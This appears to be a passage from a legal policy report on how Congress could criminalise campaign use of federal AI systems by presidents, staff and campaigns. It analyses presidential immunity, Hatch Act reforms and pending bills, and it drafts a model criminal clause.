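Congress can amend the Hatch Act and the criminal statutes, but it cannot repeal presidential immunity, because the Supreme Court based that immunity on the Constitution in its 2024 ruling. The most ambitious option within that limit is to forbid all campaign use of federal AI systems. A prosecutor could then argue that a president who used one for campaign work had no authority to do so, and that the act was therefore unofficial and not immune.

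### Whether a ban could make campaign use unofficial

The argument starts with *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel seizure case. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject. A president has the most power when Congress has authorised the act. If Congress has been silent, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the president and Congress may both have authority. A president who defies Congress has power "at its lowest ebb" and can rely only on the president's own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter. Jackson put Truman's seizure in this last category, because Congress had made clear that it did not want presidents to seize property in labour disputes.

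A president who used a federal AI system for a campaign after Congress had banned such use would have an even weaker claim than Truman had. The Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending and property, and it gives the president no power to make advertisements for a party. The Supreme Court accepted the starting point of this argument in 2024, when it wrote that a president's authority must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that courts may say so when a president acts with "authority without law". An express ban would make it clear that campaign use was beyond the president's authority.

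*Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States*, an essay in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, supports part of this argument. It criticises Chief Justice Roberts for using Jackson's *Youngstown* concurrence to justify broad exclusive powers, when Jackson had warned courts to treat claims to such powers "with caution". No president won a case in Jackson's weakest category, where the president acts against the will of Congress, until 2015. But Roberts also cited *Youngstown* with approval, so the essay concludes that courts can still stop a president who acts without legal authority. It is about lawsuits over presidential orders, and does not argue that a statute can remove immunity from prosecution.

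The main obstacle is that the 2024 ruling bars courts from treating an act as unofficial "merely because it allegedly violates a generally applicable law" (quoted in a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2024). The D.C. Circuit had reasoned that Trump's alleged acts were outside his lawful discretion because they allegedly broke criminal laws, and the Supreme Court set its judgment aside. *Youngstown* decided only whether Truman's order was valid, and nobody in that case was trying to punish him for giving it.

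A prosecutor's best reply relies on the words "generally applicable". Fraud and conspiracy laws apply to everyone and do not define the president's job, whereas a ban on campaign use would name the president and limit what one kind of government property can be used for. The defence would cite *Nixon v. Fitzgerald*, because one of the statutes in that case also restricted official authority, by limiting the grounds for removing civil servants, though it did not name the president.

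The defence would probably win if the prosecutor had nothing but the ban, because otherwise Congress could cancel immunity for any official act outside the core powers simply by denying the president authority to perform it. The ban would be more useful alongside other evidence. Courts resolve unclear cases in the president's favour, but a president would find it harder to argue that campaign work was reasonably part of the job after Congress had expressly said it was not. If a court still found the act official, the ban would help prosecutors overcome presumptive immunity by showing that Congress had regulated the subject closely. It would not help if the act was an exercise of a core power, which Congress cannot restrict.

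Some senators have proposed rejecting the ruling outright. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, introduced the *No Kings Act* on August 1, 2024, and had its text printed in the Congressional Record (2024). The bill would have denied presidents any criminal immunity that Congress had not granted and limited the Supreme Court's power to review the matter, according to BillTrack50's *No Kings Act* (2024). Senate Democrats wrote in their summary that Congress, not the Supreme Court, should determine who is subject to federal criminal laws. The bill reached the Senate calendar that September, according to Bill Sponsor, and expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

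The constitutional objection is serious because Congress would be using a statute to reverse a constitutional decision. Limiting the Court's review might not help, because lower courts would still have to consider the 2024 ruling as precedent and the justices could no longer narrow or overrule it.

### Naming the president

A more modest amendment would add "including the President and the Vice President" after "whoever" or "any person" in the offences that might apply, especially sections 595, 610 and 641 of Title 18. This would end the argument over the clear statement rule. Section 595 would need a further change, because it covers only people "employed in any administrative position".

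The House version of the *Protecting Our Democracy Act* would name the president in the federal bribery statute. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 8831 on May 14, 2026, and it went to nine committees. Adam Schiff had introduced the Senate version, S. 2838, in September 2025, and it also went to committee. If Congress names the president in only one statute, a defendant could argue that it meant to leave the president out of the others. A drafter should add a sentence ruling out that inference.

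A recent dispute over section 7217, the ban on presidential interference in tax audits, shows the value and the limits of naming the president in a statute. In May 2026 the Justice Department settled Trump's lawsuit against the IRS. An addendum signed by Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche purported to bar audits of Trump, his family and his businesses. On July 13 a federal judge wrote that the order "directly contravenes" section 7217 (quoted in Warren and Wyden, 2026). But this was not a criminal case, so it did not test immunity.

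The Nonprofit Law Blog's *President Trump … Meet Internal Revenue Code Section 7217* points out that section 7217 omits the attorney general. An attorney general who signed such an order could therefore argue that the crime does not apply. A law covering "any person, including the President" would be safer than one that lists offices. Two weeks after the judge's ruling, a senator introduced the *No Trump Immunity Act* (2026), which would forbid the Justice Department to grant the president or the president's relatives immunity for certain crimes. The bill does not address the immunity that the Supreme Court recognised.

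Applying the Hatch Act to the president is harder. A March 2026 text of the *Protecting Our Democracy Act* would apply the Hatch Act's main bans to the president and vice president in any part of the White House or its grounds that they regularly use for official duties. A president would break the rule by typing the solo order in the Oval Office, but not by typing it on the presidential aircraft or at a private club. The rule could also stop a president from taking a campaign call at work, even one the party paid for, and a court might find that this interferes too much with the presidency. A ban on using Treasury-funded staff and equipment for campaigns would apply in more places and restrict ordinary politics less.

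### Covering everyone who uses the system

Extending the whole Hatch Act to contractors would restrict private employees' political activity merely because their employer sold something to the government. It would invite a First Amendment challenge, and most of the restrictions would have nothing to do with AI. A ban on using a government-run AI system for partisan purposes would be easier to defend. It could apply equally to an engineer at an AI company, a sailor on GenAI.mil and a president, without limiting their campaign work on their own equipment.

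The same change would cover cases that section 610 misses because no employee is a victim. Congress could make it a crime to use the system for campaign work, whether or not anyone commanded an employee to do so. It could also extend section 610 to commands given to service members and contractors' staff, who can be pressured into party work as easily as civil servants.

A drafter would have to define a government-run AI system carefully, because agencies and campaigns may rent the same commercial model. The definition should depend on who pays for or controls the particular use. It should not be a crime for a campaign to use a model through its own subscription just because the Pentagon also subscribes to that model.

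Privacy law needs a related amendment to cover misuse of records that stay inside an agency. Congress could punish anyone who knowingly uses agency records for a campaign, directly or through software, and could name the White House Office so that the law covers its staff. Federal law already punishes unauthorised inspection of tax returns, and a similar rule for Social Security files would raise few constitutional objections. The rule would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge if it restricted genuine investigations or the sharing of citizenship data between governments.

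### Liability for campaigns that receive the output

Congress could make it a crime for a campaign to knowingly accept advertisements from a federal AI system. A campaign that does so is acting privately, and presidential immunity does not protect its staff. The same offence could apply to a president who accepted the advertisements as a candidate for re-election. Prosecutors could then focus on the campaign's acceptance of the material, which is much harder to describe as government work than the president's instruction to government staff.

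Existing law already punishes some recipients. Section 605 covers people who receive, for political purposes, lists of people on relief, and section 641 covers people who knowingly receive stolen or converted government property, though a prosecutor using section 641 might still have to prove that running the job counted as conversion. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2025) describes a closer model, a bill that would make clear that campaigns may not accept opposition research, polling or other non-public information about a candidate from foreign governments or parties to influence an election. Campaigns would have to certify that they had received and understood a written explanation of the ban. A similar certificate about federal AI systems would make it harder for campaign staff to claim they did not know the rule.

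The First Amendment is the main constitutional difficulty. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed an illegally recorded conversation on a public issue, because they had taken no part in the recording. A campaign that received true information about a rival could make a similar argument. The offence would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it covered accepting the government's work rather than repeating facts, and if it excluded material that anyone could obtain.

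A violation would still be hard to prove, because campaign staff may not know where the advertisements came from. A law that applied regardless of what people knew would punish innocent volunteers, so a better one would penalise staff who knew and staff who deliberately avoided finding out.

Congress could also require campaigns to pay for the computing. It already sets rules for reimbursing the cost of political events at the White House, and the March text of the *Protecting Our Democracy Act* would require the GAO to check whether administrations since 1997 had followed them. Repayment would be evidence that the computing job was political. Congress should not allow repayment as a defence, because the president's party could then buy a service that its opponents could not.

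The same text's ban on holding presidential nominating conventions on federal property offers a model for setting the amount. Under that ban, the responsible candidate or campaign committee would owe the fair market value of the convention or $50,000, whichever was greater. A minimum like this would matter far more than the market value if someone spent an evening writing advertisements with the AI system and used $3 of computing.

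### Hatch Act penalties and deadlines

The Campaign Legal Center's *Hatch Act Reform Cannot Wait* urges Congress to pass the *Protecting Our Democracy Act* to close gaps in Hatch Act enforcement. Under the bill's March text, the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) could fine White House aides and Senate-confirmed policymakers up to $50,000, compared with $1,365 now. The new maximum would still be about a tenth of the cost of the $504,000 computing job in the earlier example. The bill would also settle whether the Hatch Act covers White House staff by expressly including every White House office.

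The text would also create a new crime of knowingly breaking the Hatch Act's main bans, with a sentence of up to a year in prison and a $50,000 fine that doubled with each further violation. Applied to everyone, this seems too harsh. One employee whose case OSC publicised had sent as many as ten political messages a day while on duty. If a court treated each message as a separate violation, the fine for the tenth would be:

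$50,000 × 2⁹ = $25.6 million

Such a fine would probably violate the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. A president who controls the Justice Department could also use the new crime against career staff while protecting political allies. Limiting the crime to misuse of powerful government systems would give a hostile prosecutor fewer ordinary employees to charge.

The March text would give the president 90 days to respond after OSC recommended discipline. If the president did nothing, OSC could take the case to the MSPB. OSC would have to publish its findings within 14 days of deciding that an official had broken the law, and the president's response within 14 days of receiving it. But the text sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so OSC could avoid all these requirements by leaving a complaint open until after the election.

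Another provision could do harm because it would let OSC continue investigating a former employee only if the investigation began before that person left. The Social Security Administration discovered the "Voter Data Agreement" five months after the signer left, so the provision would have barred OSC from investigating the signer. A drafter should instead expressly allow cases against former employees for what they did in office.

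The *Hatch Act Enforcement Transparency and Accountability Act* deals only with reporting. Senators Ben Ray Luján and Martin Heinrich introduced the Senate bill, S. 806, on February 27, 2025, the same day the House bill, H.R. 1688, was introduced. LegiList, which tracks legislation, listed both as still in committee. The act would require OSC to report each year how many allegations against political appointees it had received and investigated, and to publish its full reasons whenever it found that an appointee had broken the law but did not take the case to the MSPB. Theadded publication duty would exclude most Senate-confirmed officials but cover White House aides. POGO, a government watchdog group, supports the bill partly because OSC now sends those aides' cases back to the White House.

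The 2025 bill, S. 806, is weaker than its predecessor in one respect. The Office of Senator Luján's *Hatch Act Enforcement Transparency and Accountability Act* (2023) describes a duty to tell Congress when OSC declined to investigate an appointee within 90 days of an allegation. The equivalent section of S. 806 has a heading about such decisions, but its text requires reports on complaints OSC referred for discipline. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it leaves out the cases OSC declined to investigate, which are the ones Congress most needs to hear about.

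A better rule would give OSC 120 days to finish a case against a senior official, or 30 days if the complaint arrived within three months of an election. OSC could extend the deadline once by publishing its reasons. The president might object that Congress was directing executive officials, but requiring OSC to decide and publish leaves it free to choose the outcome. Letting the MSPB fine a cabinet secretary would intrude more on the president's authority, though less than letting it remove one. The practical weakness is that presidents have dismissed the heads of both bodies without having to prove misconduct.

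### The time limit and pardons

The *Protecting Our Democracy Act* would also exclude a president's time in office from the time limit for federal charges. For the solo order in the earlier timeline, prosecutors would have until January 20, 2038 to bring most charges, or until January 20, 2042 if the president served a second term. The March text would apply the change to past crimes only if the deadline had not expired, so it would not revive expired charges, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in *Stogner v. California* (2003). This change is among the easiest to defend of those proposed here because it does not restrict anything a president may lawfully do.

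Congress has much less control over pardons. The March text would declare self-pardons void, but the Constitution determines whether a president can grant one, so courts would have the final say. The text would also treat a pardon as a possible bribe in the part of the bribery statute that protects witness testimony. That could cover a president who promised an aide a pardon in exchange for lying under oath, but it would not cover an earlier promise meant to persuade the aide to carry out a partisan order.

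### A model clause

None of these bills is directed at partisan use of federal AI systems, and neither is the *For Our Republic Act*, S. 5238, which Senator Jeff Merkley introduced on August 4, 2026. Its provisions include limits on whom presidents may nominate as inspectors general and congressional review of cuts to agency staff, according to Merkley's office. As of early December 2026, no bill aimed specifically at campaign use of federal AI was publicly known. The bills still in committee will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

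A short criminal clause could read:

> (a) No person, including the President and the Vice President, may knowingly use a federal AI system, or direct its use, to produce material for a campaign or political party. No federal office gives its holder authority for such use. (b) No candidate, campaign or political party, and no person acting for one, may accept material knowing that it came from a violation of subsection (a). (c) The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum fine is $250,000 or three times the market value of the computing, whichever is greater. Repayment is not a defence. (d) A "federal AI system" is an AI model, with its computing power and data, when a federal body runs it or pays for the use in question. (e) Material is "for" a campaign or party if the campaign or party requests or receives it, or if the material contains a request to vote for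 or against a candidate or party. This section does not cover material available to the public on equal terms, or help to candidates that another statute authorises.

Subsection (e) relies on outward facts rather than motive, so a prosecutor could point to the request, the delivery or the words of the message. The last exception matters because the Secret Service protects some candidates and might use AI to warn their campaigns of threats.

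The second sentence of subsection (a) contains the *Youngstown* argument. If a court held that this sentence does not affect immunity, the rest of the clause could still apply to staff, contractors and campaigns, and to a president acting unofficially.

### The four orders under the clause

| Order | Does the clause apply? | Who could face a charge? | Would the president be immune? |
|---|---|---|---|
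| Messaging | Yes | Staff, aides, the president and knowing recipients | Probably not if the party commissioned the work |
| Matching | Yes, if the lists are for the party | Staff, aides, the president and knowing recipients | Possibly, if the Justice Department ran the match |
| File-search | No | Nobody under this clause | Almost certainly for directing the department's search |
| Solo | Yes | The president and knowing recipients | Probably not |

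In the messaging order, the clause would cover a contractor or service member who ran the job, neither of whom the Hatch Act covers. The clause would not cover an agency that praised the president's tax plan under its own name without mentioning an election. Closing that gap by banning favourable descriptions of government policy would restrict ordinary presidential work, and the ban would be much easier to challenge in court.

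The matching order would violate the clause as soon as staff used the system to build a list the party had requested, even if they never sent it. If the Justice Department made the list during a fraud investigation, the president might be immune for ordering the match. Party staff who knowingly accepted the list would have no such protection. Prosecutors could also charge them without proving which privacy law the government had broken.

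The clause would matter most for the solo order. Prosecutors would not need to show that an employee received a command, that there was a second conspirator or that the job delayed government work. A few dollars' worth of computing would be enough for a felony. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the president typed the request, and the president could still claim that the advertisements were notes for an official speech. If the campaign had asked for the advertisements, subsection (e) would settle whether the clause applied, and the campaign's request would also be good evidence that the act was unofficial.

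The clause leaves out the file-search order by design. Congress could extend it to any use meant to "help or harm" a candidate, but prosecutors would then have to prove that an investigation had a political purpose, and the president would probably have absolute immunity for directing it. The wider wording might also discourage honest investigators from examining a candidate who had committed a crime. Under the *Protecting Our Democracy Act*, according to Senator Schiff's office, the attorney general would instead have to keep a log of certain contacts between the White House and the Justice Department and give it to the department's inspector general every six months. A president might call even that an intrusion on a core power, and the inspector general might not learn of a request made soon after one report until after the election.
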